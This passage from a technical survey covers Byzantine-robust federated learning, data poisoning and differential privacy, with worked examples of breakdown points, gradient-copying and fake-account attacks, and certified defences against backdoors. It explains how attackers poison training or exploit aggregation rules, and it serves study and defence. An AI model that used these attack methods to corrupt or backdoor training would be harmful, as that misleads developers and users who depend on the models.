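Robust rules can fail on conflicting data even without an attacker. Suppose 11 honest contributors send −1 and 10 send 1. The average is close to zero, but the median is −1. Karimireddy and colleagues tested for this problem with 20 honest contributors and a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which each digit had a fraction as many pictures as the one before. They either mixed the pictures among contributors or divided them by digit.

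In a separate test on balanced data, five of 25 contributors were Byzantine. All five picked the same honest contributor and copied whatever it sent. The table gives test accuracy for both experiments.

| How the server combines updates | No attackers, mixed data | No attackers, divided data | Copying attack, mixed data | Copying attack, divided data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
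| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Krum selects the single update that is closest to its neighbours, and centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from an initial guess. Without attackers, Krum and the two medians did worse on the divided data because they learned only the two or three most common classes. They made errors on rare but honest data that the ordinary average handled well.

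The copying attack exploits the same weakness. The copied gradients are genuine, so the server cannot find the copies by checking whether an update is plausible. Five extra copies of one contributor's updates were enough to make some rules give too little weight to the other classes. Averaging did better than most robust rules against this attack, but it would give no protection against attackers who sent huge values instead. Centred clipping avoided the collapse, although Karimireddy and colleagues had to choose its clipping limit in advance.

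### Why attackers can win with less than half

When B is above zero, attackers may need far fewer than half of the contributors. Allouah and colleagues prove that the breakdown point, the fraction of Byzantine contributors at which no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee, is

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below this fraction, the error that an algorithm can guarantee is still at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

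The table works out both results for 100 contributors.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most attackers below it | Smallest guaranteed error with nine attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49 | 0.014 G²/μ |
| 2 | 25% | 24 | 0.018 G²/μ |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9 | 1.125 G²/μ |

The proof depends on contributors who have little stake in the outcome. Suppose that, of 100 contributors, 25 have data that favour a parameter value of 0, 25 have data that favour a distant value z, and 50 have data that fit any value equally well. At most 25 contributors are Byzantine. If those who favour z are the attackers, the best value for the honest contributors is 0, but if those who favour 0 are the attackers, the best value is z. The server has no way to distinguish these cases, and z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

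This example satisfies the bound with B² equal to 2. In either case, a third of the honest contributors send some gradient g and the rest send zero, so the average is g/3 and the spread is 2g²/9, which is twice the square of the average. With 24 contributors on each side and 52 in the middle, the spread would be about 2.17 times the square of the average, which exceeds the bound.

In the full proof, Allouah and colleagues use quadratic losses in which the middle group slightly favours 0. At or above the breakdown point, they can make this preference as weak as they like while moving z further away, so the error is unbounded. Below it, the bound on dissimilarity limits how weak they can make the preference, and the formula comes from the largest error they can force. A robust version of gradient descent comes within a constant factor of that error, though known aggregation rules do not achieve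 this all the way to the breakdown point.

The middle group resembles contributors who know nothing about a rare subject. If one honest contributor in 100 has data that affect a parameter, and losses are quadratic as above, B² is 99 and the breakdown point is one in 101. With 10,000 honest contributors, 100 attackers are enough to reach it. Only 100 of the honest contributors know anything about the subject, so the breakdown point is where false reports equal true ones. An honest majority across the platform offers no protection if almost none of its members can contradict the attackers.

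The theorem shows that once 9.1% of contributors are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee success on every problem that satisfies the bound with a B² of 9. Some of those problems may be easy, so a dataset with that B² does not necessarily fail. B can be hard to measure. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² never has to exceed 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest contributor's loss. If L is five times μ, a B² of 9 is always enough, but a smaller value may describe the data equally well.

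Their experiments are consistent with a breakdown point below one half. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest contributors, each holding pictures from one class, and between one and nine Byzantine contributors, who reversed their gradients. They tested four robust rules, each combined with a step that first averages similar gradients, and all four failed to converge once more than a quarter of the contributors were Byzantine.

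That matches the theoretical value for a B² of 2, but the experiment did not show that B² was 2. The rules also have lower breakdown points than the best possible, so another rule might have worked. In a linear regression with 20 honest contributors, the theory predicted the general shape of the measured errors. Above a quarter, however, the predicted limit was higher than the loss before training, so it gave no useful guarantee.

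### Can false data do as much as false gradients?

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in one setting, an attacker who only poisons data can produce the same models as a Byzantine contributor, even though only the data poisoner has to compute gradients as instructed.

The setting is personalised federated learning, in which contributors keep their data, and each user n has a local model θ_n as well as a share in a common model ρ. Training minimises

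$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n,\mathcal D_n)+\sum_n \mathcal R(\rho,\theta_n)$$

where the first sum measures how badly each local model fits its user's data D_n, and the second penalises local models for being far from the common one. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex and the learning rate is constant. It also assumes that users who supply enough honest data get a local model close to the one they prefer, whatever everyone else sends. Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the common model to a target with gradients that settle to a fixed value if and only if false data can bring the model as close to that target as he likes.

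Suppose the model has one parameter and the penalty is the squared distance, so the common parameter is the average of the local ones. Ten honest users have so much data that their local parameters stay near 0. An attacker wants the common parameter to be 1. He could send gradients that cancel the pull of the others, or he could make his own local parameter 11, because the average of ten zeros and one 11 is 1. To make it 11, he invents questions, answers them as a model with parameter 11 would, and supplies enough examples for training to reproduce that model. This attack relies on the same guarantee that lets honest users with unusual preferences get the models they want.

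Because of the equivalence, the earlier impossibility results also apply to poisoned data. No algorithm can give a useful guarantee if at least half of the users supply poisoned data, and the constant C still cannot be below f/(N − f).

Some attacks are easy to notice or need many false examples. In linear regression with a squared penalty, a single false example is enough, but the size of its input must grow in proportion to the number of users, and its answer in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier filter could catch it. The attacker can use inputs of ordinary size instead, but then needs a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of users.

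Farhadkhani and colleagues also devised an attack that needs little information. The attacker works out the other users' total gradient from how the common model changed in the last round, then sends whatever gradient would move the model to his target. In a test on MNIST, one attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 pictures each and tried to make the model label every digit as the next one up. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the plain distance, which limits each user's influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues then turned the gradient attack into a successful data-poisoning attack.

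Deep networks generally do not meet the theorem's conditions. Swapping two neurons can leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so a user has no single set of preferred parameters for training to recover. The theory does apply to training only the last layer of a network while the other layers stay fixed. Even then, the attacker has to find real inputs that produce the internal representations the attack requires.

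### The same limit without personal models

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, remove the need for personalisation. They prove that f contributors can force an error of order fG²/(nμ) by poisoning data alone, the same order as in the earlier limit. A robust algorithm keeps the error to that order even when those contributors can send anything, so allowing false gradients worsens the best achievable error by at most a constant factor. The result assumes that B is zero and training draws fresh examples at every step. The loss need not be convex, but its gradient must stay large wherever the loss is well above its minimum.

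When honest contributors all draw from the same data, G is zero and attackers cannot force any lasting error, but they can slow training. Normally, having many contributors helps average out the noise in their samples. With f attackers among n contributors, the number of steps needed to overcome that noise is at least of order (1 + f)/n, compared with 1/n without attackers. Nine attackers among 100 contributors can therefore make this part of training about ten times as long, ignoring constants.

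The 2024 analysis also compares a few wholly corrupted contributors with a little poison in everyone's data. If each contributor has m examples, of which the attacker may corrupt b, the best achievable error is of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}+\frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where σ² limits the variance of gradients within one contributor's data. Suppose an attacker can corrupt 10% of all examples. Spread evenly, they cause an error of order 0.1σ²/μ. If they fill the datasets of 10% of contributors, the error is of order 0.1G²/μ. Controlling whole contributors is therefore more damaging when people differ more from one another than their own examples do.

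### When false gradients do more damage

These limits on error concern how well a model fits the honest contributors' data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. It measures stability, which is how much the model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. An unstable learner may fit quirks of its training set that don't hold in new data.

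One rule averages the n − f gradients that agree most closely, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of attackers. For convex losses, poisoned data add instability of order f/(n − f). Byzantine contributors add instability of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up a third or more of the total. With 15 contributors and five attackers, the two expressions equal 0.5 and 1. With seven attackers, they are about 0.9 and 2.6.

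Byzantine contributors can do more because they can react to what honest contributors send. Suppose that among 15 contributors, five honest ones always send 1 and five always send −1, so their average is 0. The five attackers send 2. The server keeps the ten numbers that agree most closely, which are the 1s and 2s, so it discards every −1 and gets an average of 1.5. If a single honest example had been different, the attackers would notice the slight change in the honest gradients and could instead send a very large number, which the server would discard, leaving an average close to 0. Changing one example can therefore determine whether the attackers corrupt every step of training.

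An attacker who can only poison data cannot do this, because he has to choose his data before training and the gradients it produces obey the same limits as honest ones. The poisoned data can still create a near-tie in which changing one honest example makes the server replace up to f of the contributors it was using, which explains the smaller rate.

Boudou and colleagues then constructed a data distribution on which this difference in stability becomes a difference in error on new data. The ratio of the errors is at least of order

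$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}$$

which is 2 when a third of contributors are Byzantine and exceeds √n/2 near one half. In simulations on their constructed problem, with 15 contributors, Byzantine attacks also did more damage than the worst poisoning when there were fewer than five attackers. For that range they have no proof that the rates differ, so the true gap may be only a constant factor. The proven gap also concerns one aggregation rule and a third or more of the contributors, which is already a very severe attack.

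The 2022 equivalence theorem covers both the squared penalty, which makes the common model an ordinary average of the local ones, and the plain-distance penalty, which makes it a geometric median. Boudou and colleagues object that the equivalence covers only ordinary averaging, which gives no guarantee against attackers. This objection is fair for the squared penalty but does not apply to the plain-distance penalty.

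What the attacker knows better explains why the conclusions differ. In the equivalence theorem, he can tailor his false data to the honest users' actual datasets. In the stability analysis, he knows only the distributions those datasets come from, so he must use the same false data even if one honest example changes. Proofs that each update comes from a dataset fixed in advance would impose that restriction on a Byzantine contributor, but he could still choose a false dataset at the start.

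### Fake accounts and the attacker's share

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number or share of attackers, which one person with enough fake accounts can exceed. If there are H honest contributors and an attacker controls s fake accounts, his share is s/(H + s). Setting this equal to 1/(2 + B²) gives the number of accounts at which guarantees fail:

$$s=\frac{H}{1+B^2}$$

With 1,000 honest contributors, the attacker needs 1,000 fake accounts when B² is 0, 334 when it is 2, and 100 when it is 9. More disagreement therefore makes an attack cheaper, even at the same price per account. Recruiting more honest people may not help if they also bring more varied data. If a platform grew from 1,000 honest contributors to 2,000 while B² rose from 2 to 9, the attacker would need 200 fake accounts instead of 334.

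Fake accounts do damage before they reach this number. As H and s vary, the smallest error an algorithm can guarantee is proportional to s/(H − (1 + B²)s). With 1,000 honest contributors and a B² of 9, this expression is 0.1 for 50 fake accounts, 0.9 for 90 and 9.9 for 99, so the last few accounts add the most error.

Many robust rules also need the server to state in advance how many attackers to expect. Suppose 100 honest contributors send numbers between 0 and 1, and the server uses a trimmed mean that discards ten values at each end. If an attacker registers 30 accounts that each send 1,000, 20 of those values remain after trimming and the mean is about 182. Discarding 40 values at each end would remove all the fake ones, but it would also remove 50 honest ones, including any from honest contributors with unusual data.

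A cap on the attacker's share is therefore an assumption about how people obtain accounts, and an aggregation rule cannot enforce it. If accounts are free, the attacker can bring his share as close to 100% as he likes. A cap may be reasonable in a company's own data centre, where each contributor is a machine the company installed. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* allows contributors to be social-media accounts, but it also assumes that honest participants can authenticate the source of each message to prevent Sybil attacks. A digital signature shows which account sent a message, but one person can hold several accounts, so the assumption also requires some control over who can register.

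The same difficulty affects Hoang's proposal to compute one gradient per source instead of one per example. This stops an attacker from gaining influence by posting more from one source, but he can still create more sources. Each can hold an entirely false dataset or copy an honest contributor, as in the MNIST experiment.

Limiting each person to one account would restore a meaningful cap on fake accounts, but real people may also supply misleading data. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend training only on data with a verified source, though they warn that authentic users have reasons to promote products or opinions. In content moderation, there may be no agreed truth, so these users can always claim that their data express an honest view. Discarding their data as outliers risks silencing a real minority.

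## Does limiting the influence of each example resolve the conflict?

A developer who cannot tell honest training examples from false ones could instead limit how much any single example affects the model. Differential privacy, which researchers designed to protect people's data, sets such a limit. The limit applies to an attacker's examples, but also to the rare honest examples that an accurate model may have to memorise.

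A learner A that makes random choices is ε-differentially private if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ by one example and every set E of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E]$$

Under pure differential privacy with ε at 0.1, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. Approximate differential privacy adds a small constant δ to the upper limit on the probability, which permits slightly larger changes.

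### What one example can change

If a learner is ε-differentially private, an attacker who inserts b examples can reduce its probability of answering a given question correctly by at most a factor of e^(bε), because each insertion is one change to the training set. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove this bound for any non-negative cost function that the attacker tries to minimise. If ε is 0.1 and the learner is right 95% of the time, ten poisoned examples cannot reduce that figure below about 35%.

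The definition also covers the models that answer wrongly, which gives a better bound when errors are rare. Ten poisoned examples can raise a 5% error rate to at most 13.6%, so accuracy stays at or above 86.4%.

The same limit applies to clean examples. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and without any relevant examples the learner picks the right one 10% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, one clean example can raise that to at most about 11%. The table gives the limits for the same ε, using whichever bound is tighter.

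| Examples added | Lowest accuracy if they are poisoned, starting from 95% | Highest accuracy if they are honest, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 86.4% | 27.2% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| 30 | 4.7% | 95.5% |

No private learner with this ε can go from 10% to 95% with fewer than 29 honest examples. So the protection in the middle column is available only for facts that many examples support, unless the learner can work out the answer from other data.

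The Graz page can raise the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 95% on its own only if ε is at least 2.9. With ε that large, the definition also allows a single false page to cut the chance from 95% to 10%.

Changing ε does not improve the trade-off between resisting poisoned examples and learning from honest ones. If a model starts with a 95% probability of giving an answer, that probability is guaranteed to stay at or above 50% with up to about 2.3/ε poisoned examples, but the model needs at least 2.9/ε honest examples to learn the answer. To get this guarantee against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need an ε of about 0.009, and the model would then need at least 314 honest documents to learn it.

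The definition also caps the memorisation score at (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). When ε is 0.1, no example can score above 0.05. A score of 0.5, Feldman's suggested threshold, requires an ε of at least 1.1.

The effect on overall accuracy can be large. In the earlier example, half of the data come from rare groups that average one training example each. With ten possible labels, a learner that repeats every label it has seen is about 83% accurate. A private learner with an ε of 0.1 is at most about 56% accurate, because its accuracy on the rare half cannot exceed 11%.

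### How private learners fare under attack

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' theorem knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will add. Ma and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes such an attacker could make to particular training sets.

In one experiment, a differentially private logistic regression with an ε of 0.1 learned to recognise abnormal spines from the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. By altering at most 100 records, an attacker made it classify ten similar abnormal patients as normal. The theorem gives practically no protection against 100 changes, because e^(0.1 × 100) is about 22,000. By contrast, in a synthetic problem with 317 training points, changing ten points achieved little.

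The attacks always did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that a bound tailored to a particular learner might be tighter, or that better attacks might exist. When they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 and let the attacker change 100 points, the damage came closer to the theoretical limit.

Approximate privacy gives a weaker guarantee than pure privacy, which keeps the probability of a correct answer above zero however many examples an attacker changes. With approximate privacy, this is guaranteed only up to a finite number of changes, because each change can reduce the probability by a further small amount that depends on δ.

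### Certificates from private training

Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD. At each step, this algorithm picks a random batch of examples, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the result. A single pair of ε and δ describes the resulting privacy only loosely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the smallest valid δ for every ε, which gives tighter certificates against poisoning.

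They also correct an earlier certificate by Liu and others (2023), who assumed that changing several examples could shift the sum of clipped gradients no further than changing one. Changing r examples can shift the sum r times as far, so the earlier certificate overstated robustness.

The settings that Saxena and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 show how the protection limits what a model can learn from a single image. Each batch had about 128 of the 50,000 training images, each image's gradient was limited to length 1, and the noise added at each step had a standard deviation of 3 in every direction. Over eight passes through the data, one image is used in about eight of the 3,125 steps. Even if its gradient always has length 1 and points the same way, it contributes only about 8 in that direction, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 168.

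Saxena and colleagues found that, at such settings, training behaves much like adding noise from a bell curve once. Under that approximation, if 95% of trained models give the same answer, it remains the most common answer after any 34 images are added or removed, which is about 0.07% of the training set. The same calculation limits how much a model can learn from unpoisoned images. One image can raise a 10% chance of a correct answer to at most about 10.9%, and reaching 95% takes at least about 60 images.

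A partition-and-vote defence with 100 parts, which Saxena and colleagues also tested, can certify robustness to at most about 50 changes. The private certificate also requires many trained models, because the developer must estimate how often each answer occurs. To be 99.9% confident that an answer occurs at least 95% of the time, the developer must train at least 135 models, even if they all agree. The developer can reuse the same models for every test image.

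These models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining helps accuracy because it leaves less to learn in the private stage, but the certificate covers only poison in that stage.

A backdoor attacker also alters the test input, so Saxena and colleagues add noise to the test image and combine the two guarantees. The combined certificate applies only to triggers that change the pixel values by a small total amount, which excludes large triggers such as a pasted hat.

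Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify robustness to poisoning without private training. They train models on random subsets of the data and add noise to the training inputs, the labels and the test input. Their certificates cover attackers who replace examples, but not those who insert or delete them.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes existing privacy-based guarantees as statistical and limited to certain poisoning scenarios. Its method follows training step by step and computes a region that contains every model the permitted changes to the training data could produce. Unlike DP-SGD, it does not require adding noise to training, but the region may also include models that those changes could not produce.

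### From robustness to privacy and back

A private learner automatically resists a small amount of poisoned data, but a robust algorithm is not necessarily private. Suppose 51 people report an income of 0 and 50 report a million. The median is 0, but changing one person's answer from 0 to a million would make the median a million. The median is robust when most honest values lie close together, whereas privacy has to hold for every dataset, including this one. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out this difference and adds that a private algorithm must be insensitive to changes in ordinary examples, not just outliers.

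The gap is narrower around a particular dataset. An algorithm's local sensitivity is how much its output can change when someone modifies the dataset at hand, rather than the worst possible dataset. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) notes that low local sensitivity throughout a neighbourhood of insertions and deletions is equivalent to adversarial robustness in statistics.

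*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) gives a general method for converting a robust algorithm into a private one with comparable accuracy. For each possible answer t, let len(S, t) be the smallest number of examples that someone would have to change in S to make the robust algorithm output t. The private algorithm then chooses t at random, with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{len}(S,t)/2}$$

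Changing one example changes each of these counts by at most one. Each answer's weight and the total weight therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The private algorithm is accurate because the robust algorithm would give an inaccurate answer only after many changes to the data. Suppose there are a million possible answers, ε is 0.1, and the robust algorithm stays accurate after any 400 changes. Each inaccurate answer then has a weight below e^(−20), compared with 1 for the robust algorithm's original answer, so the private algorithm gives an inaccurate answer at most 0.2% of the time.

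If the robust algorithm tolerated only 100 changes, this argument would fail, because a million answers with a weight of e^(−5) each could together outweigh the good one. In general, the algorithm has to tolerate more than 2 ln(K)/ε changes, where K is the number of possible answers. If the answer consists of 100 numbers with 100 possible values each, this is about 9,200 changes, so an algorithm that tolerates 1% corruption would need at least 920,000 examples. The conversion does not help with Marander's birthplace, because a single page can change the answer.

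The method can also take an impractical amount of computation, because finding each count may require searching a vast number of alternative datasets. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar conversion and makes it efficient for some problems, including estimating the mean of bell-shaped data. The developer must know a bounded region that contains the true parameters, unless the robust algorithm meets a stronger condition and approximate privacy is acceptable.

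The definition of differential privacy implies a degree of robustness. If a private algorithm with privacy parameter ε fails with probability β on clean data, it fails with probability at most βe^(kε) after k examples are changed. With 10,000 examples and an ε of 0.1, β must be below about one in two million to guarantee a failure rate below 1% when 1% of the data are false. When 10% are false, β must be below 10^(−45).

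Hopkins and colleagues credit this direction to Georgiev and Hopkins (2022). They see the two results together as a hint that private and robust estimation may be equivalent, and show that the two are equivalent for sufficiently well-behaved problems. But they discuss other problems in which the best robust algorithm does not convert into the best private one.

Robustness certificates can also reduce the noise needed for privacy. Methods that protect privacy by adding noise to a model's predictions normally add enough for the worst possible dataset. Sosnin and colleagues use their certificates to bound how much predictions can change near the actual dataset, so they can add less noise where the predictions are stable.

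### The cost of privacy in many dimensions

For a large model, even the average of many examples is expensive to release privately. Suppose each of N people holds a list of d numbers, which is a vector of length at most R. A standard lower bound shows that, for fixed privacy parameters, any algorithm with approximate privacy must on some datasets have a squared error of at least the order of

$$\frac{d\,R^2}{N^2}$$

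as long as this is smaller than R². A simple algorithm comes close to this limit. One person can move the average by at most 2R/N, so the algorithm can hide that person's influence by adding noise of order R/N to each of the d numbers. The squares of these noises add up to dR²/N².

With 10,000 people, a million dimensions and an R of 1, the bound is 0.01, ignoring constants. The average of a random sample of 10,000 people normally has a squared error of at most 0.0001, so privacy makes the error about 100 times larger. That ratio is d/N, so privacy becomes the main source of error once there are more dimensions than people. With 1,000 people, the bound reaches 1, an error the algorithm could match by ignoring the data.

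In training, the vectors are gradients, and the clipping limit takes the place of R. A lower limit requires less noise but further shortens long gradients, which often come from examples the model has not yet learned, including rare ones.

Privacy is cheaper when d is moderate. For bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, Hopkins and colleagues estimate the mean to within α using about

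$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2}+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}+\frac{d\log R}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where R now bounds the length of the true mean. The first term is necessary even without privacy. If d is 100 and α is 0.1, it equals 10,000, while the second term is only 1,000 for an ε of 1. For an ε of 0.01, the second term rises to 100,000. The algorithm also tolerates a small fraction η of false examples, which add roughly η to the error.

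### Contributors who do not trust the server

These calculations assume that one trusted party collects the data and adds the noise. In distributed training, contributors may want to hide their data even from the server, so each has to add noise before sending anything. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, study this setting when some contributors are Byzantine, meaning that they can send arbitrary updates. They prove a lower bound on the error of every algorithm that is both private and robust, and give an algorithm whose error nearly matches that bound.

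Part of the loss in accuracy comes from privacy alone. If each of n contributors holds m examples and adds its own noise, that noise must be of order 1/m to hide one example among m. A trusted server would need noise of order only 1/(nm), because it hides one example among all nm. Averaging cancels some of the contributors' noise, but the squared error from the noise is still n times as large as with a trusted server.

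The noise also helps attackers. Suppose 90 honest contributors all hold the value 0 and ten attackers send huge numbers. Without noise, the median is 0. If each honest contributor adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of σ, the attackers move the median to about 0.14σ. The noise spreads out the honest values, and attackers can exploit that spread just as they exploit real differences between people. Stronger privacy requires a larger σ, so it lets attackers move the median further.

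A developer can reduce any one of these problems by giving up something else. With a trusted server, contributors can add much less noise. Without attackers, the server can average the messages so that the noise cancels out. If accuracy matters less, contributors can add as much noise as they like.

### Private training on long-tailed data

Bagdasaryan and others (2019) found in experiments that private training reduced accuracy more for minority classes than for majority ones. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses theoretically how clipping and noise produce this effect in a two-layer neural network.

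Zhang and colleagues model each training input as having two parts. The first contains a feature that all members of the input's class share, and the second contains a pattern particular to that input, drawn from a distribution that depends on the class. The network memorises an input to the extent that its weights line up with the second part. They prove a lower bound on how much this alignment grows during DP-SGD. Halving the clipping limit halves the guaranteed growth at each step, other things being equal, and the added noise reduces the total further.

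A lower guaranteed minimum does not by itself prove that the network memorises less, but Zhang and colleagues also analyse the test error directly and find it significantly larger on long-tailed inputs than on the data as a whole. They report that experiments with small networks on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with the theory.

Their "long-tailed" inputs are those whose particular pattern lines up strongly with the weights of a network trained without privacy, and they need not belong to rare groups. The theorem also assumes that each batch contains a fixed fraction of the training set, whereas the batches in Saxena and colleagues' experiments contained about 0.3%. The analysis therefore supports Feldman's account of why private learners do badly on rare cases, but it does not measure the loss for a large model trained in the usual way.

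Zhang and colleagues cite Shi and others (2025), who showed that private training can also generalise better than ordinary training when the useful signal in the data is strong enough. The network then loses little by memorising less, since much of what it would have memorised is noise. But on long-tailed data, the pattern particular to an input may be the only clue to its label, so memorising less may reduce accuracy.

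### Poison that exposes other people's data

Poisoning can also make a model reveal more about honest contributors. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a small amount of false data can make it much easier to find out whether a particular person's example was in the training set, or to recover private details from it. False data can make an honest example look like an exception, so the model has to rely more on that example to fit it, which in effect raises its memorisation score.

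Filtering for accuracy may miss such an attack, because the model can keep working normally. Differential privacy limits it because its guarantee holds for every training set, including a poisoned one. Removing one honest example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, however much false data an attacker adds. The same guarantee prevents the model from relying heavily on an honest example, even when it is the only source for a rare fact.

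## Which assumptions make accuracy and robustness compatible?

A developer can use rare honest data and still resist false data if an assumption rules out the cases behind the impossibility results, where the two can't be told apart. The developer might assume that honest contributors nearly agree, that several of them hold each fact, that some examples are verified, or that each account belongs to a different person. Each assumption has a drawback, which usually affects knowledge that few people hold.

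### When honest contributors nearly agree

Suppose that fewer than half of the contributors are Byzantine, and that the honest ones all have plenty of examples from the same source. Their gradients are then nearly equal, and a robust rule can follow them. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues rate each rule F by a robustness coefficient κ. If at most f of n contributors are Byzantine, then for any vectors they send and any group S of n − f contributors that might be the honest ones, the rule must satisfy

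$$\big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\big\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big\|x_i-\bar x_S\big\|^2$$

In words, the squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest vectors around their average. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds of training, the best model found so far has an honest gradient whose squared length is at most

$$4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\Delta_0}{T}$$

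where L is the largest curvature of the honest loss and Δ₀ is how far that loss started above its minimum. If G is zero, more rounds bring the gradient as close to zero as the developer likes. Otherwise the first term remains however long training lasts.

Even when contributors' data come from identical sources, G is not exactly zero, because gradients computed from small samples differ. G² is inversely proportional to the number of examples per contributor, but it also grows with the number of parameters. Contributors to a model with billions of parameters rarely have enough data to keep G small.

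Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can also reach the exact optimum when honest contributors' gradients differ along the way, as long as one model is best for all of them. In that case G is zero but B is not. They argue that this usually holds for models with enough parameters to fit everyone's data. Honest gradients then shrink towards zero as training approaches the shared optimum, so false ones stand out. The theorem applies only when this disagreement is small. With 10% Byzantine contributors and its constant set to 1, B² must be below about 0.17, whereas the breakdown point would allow values up to 8.

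A large model cannot fit everyone's data if people answer the same question differently, as they do when asked who the greatest tennis player is. The guarantee also covers only the average loss on honest data, which a backdoor can leave unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues describe targeted backdoors in this setting as an open problem.

### Mixing each vector with its neighbours

When honest contributors differ, Krum, the median and the geometric median can have a squared error about as large as the spread among the honest vectors, even with one attacker among 100. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, reduces this spread first. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself, and then applies one of these rules.

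Suppose four honest contributors send (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), so the honest average is (2, 2). A fifth contributor, the attacker, copies (4, 4). The server assumes one of the five is an attacker, so it averages four vectors each time.

| Vector sent | Its four nearest vectors | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0), (0, 0), (4, 4), (4, 4) | (3, 2) |
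| (0, 4) | (0, 4), (0, 0), (4, 4), (4, 4) | (2, 3) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 4), (4, 4), (4, 0), (0, 4) | (3, 3) |
| (4, 4), the copy | (4, 4), (4, 4), (4, 0), (0, 4) | (3, 3) |

Mixing moves the coordinate-wise median from (4, 4) to (3, 3), which halves its distance from the honest average of (2, 2). The honest vectors' mean squared distance from that average falls from 8 to 1. If the attacker had sent (100, 100) instead, mixing would have moved every honest vector to (2, 2), because none of them would have had the attacker's vector among its four nearest.

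The method works because at most f attackers' vectors can enter any group of n − f, and each must be at least as close as the honest vector it displaces. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing multiplies the honest vectors' mean squared distance from their original average by at most 8f/(n − f). With one attacker among 100 contributors, this limit is about 0.08. The bound guarantees a reduction only if fewer than one contributor in nine is Byzantine, so it doesn't guarantee one in the example above, where the actual reduction was eightfold.

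### Averaging random buckets

Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the spread with a different method they call bucketing. The server shuffles the vectors, divides them into buckets of at most s, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages.

With the same five vectors and an s of 2, each shuffle produces two pairs and one vector left over. One shuffle pairs (0, 0) with (4, 4) and (4, 0) with (0, 4), leaving the copy alone. The averages are (2, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the median is (2, 2), which is correct. Another shuffle pairs (0, 0) with (4, 0) and (0, 4) with (4, 4). The averages are (2, 0), (2, 4) and (4, 4), and the median is (2, 4), which is wrong by 2. Of the 15 equally likely ways to fill the buckets, nine give the right answer and six are wrong by 2.

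Bucketing divides the expected squared difference between honest vectors by s, but it can multiply the attackers' share by s, because one false vector can spoil a whole bucket. In the example, one attacker among five contributors becomes one spoiled bucket among three. Two attackers could spoil two of the three and control the median. In the worst case, most buckets stay honest only if s is at most about n/(2f).

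Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average. If a shuffle puts identical vectors in the same bucket, the bucket averages differ as much as the original vectors did, and attackers can do damage in those rounds. Mixing does not use a shuffle, so its guarantee holds in every round.

They compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 contributors, four of them Byzantine, and very unequal data. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

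| Robust rule | Used alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
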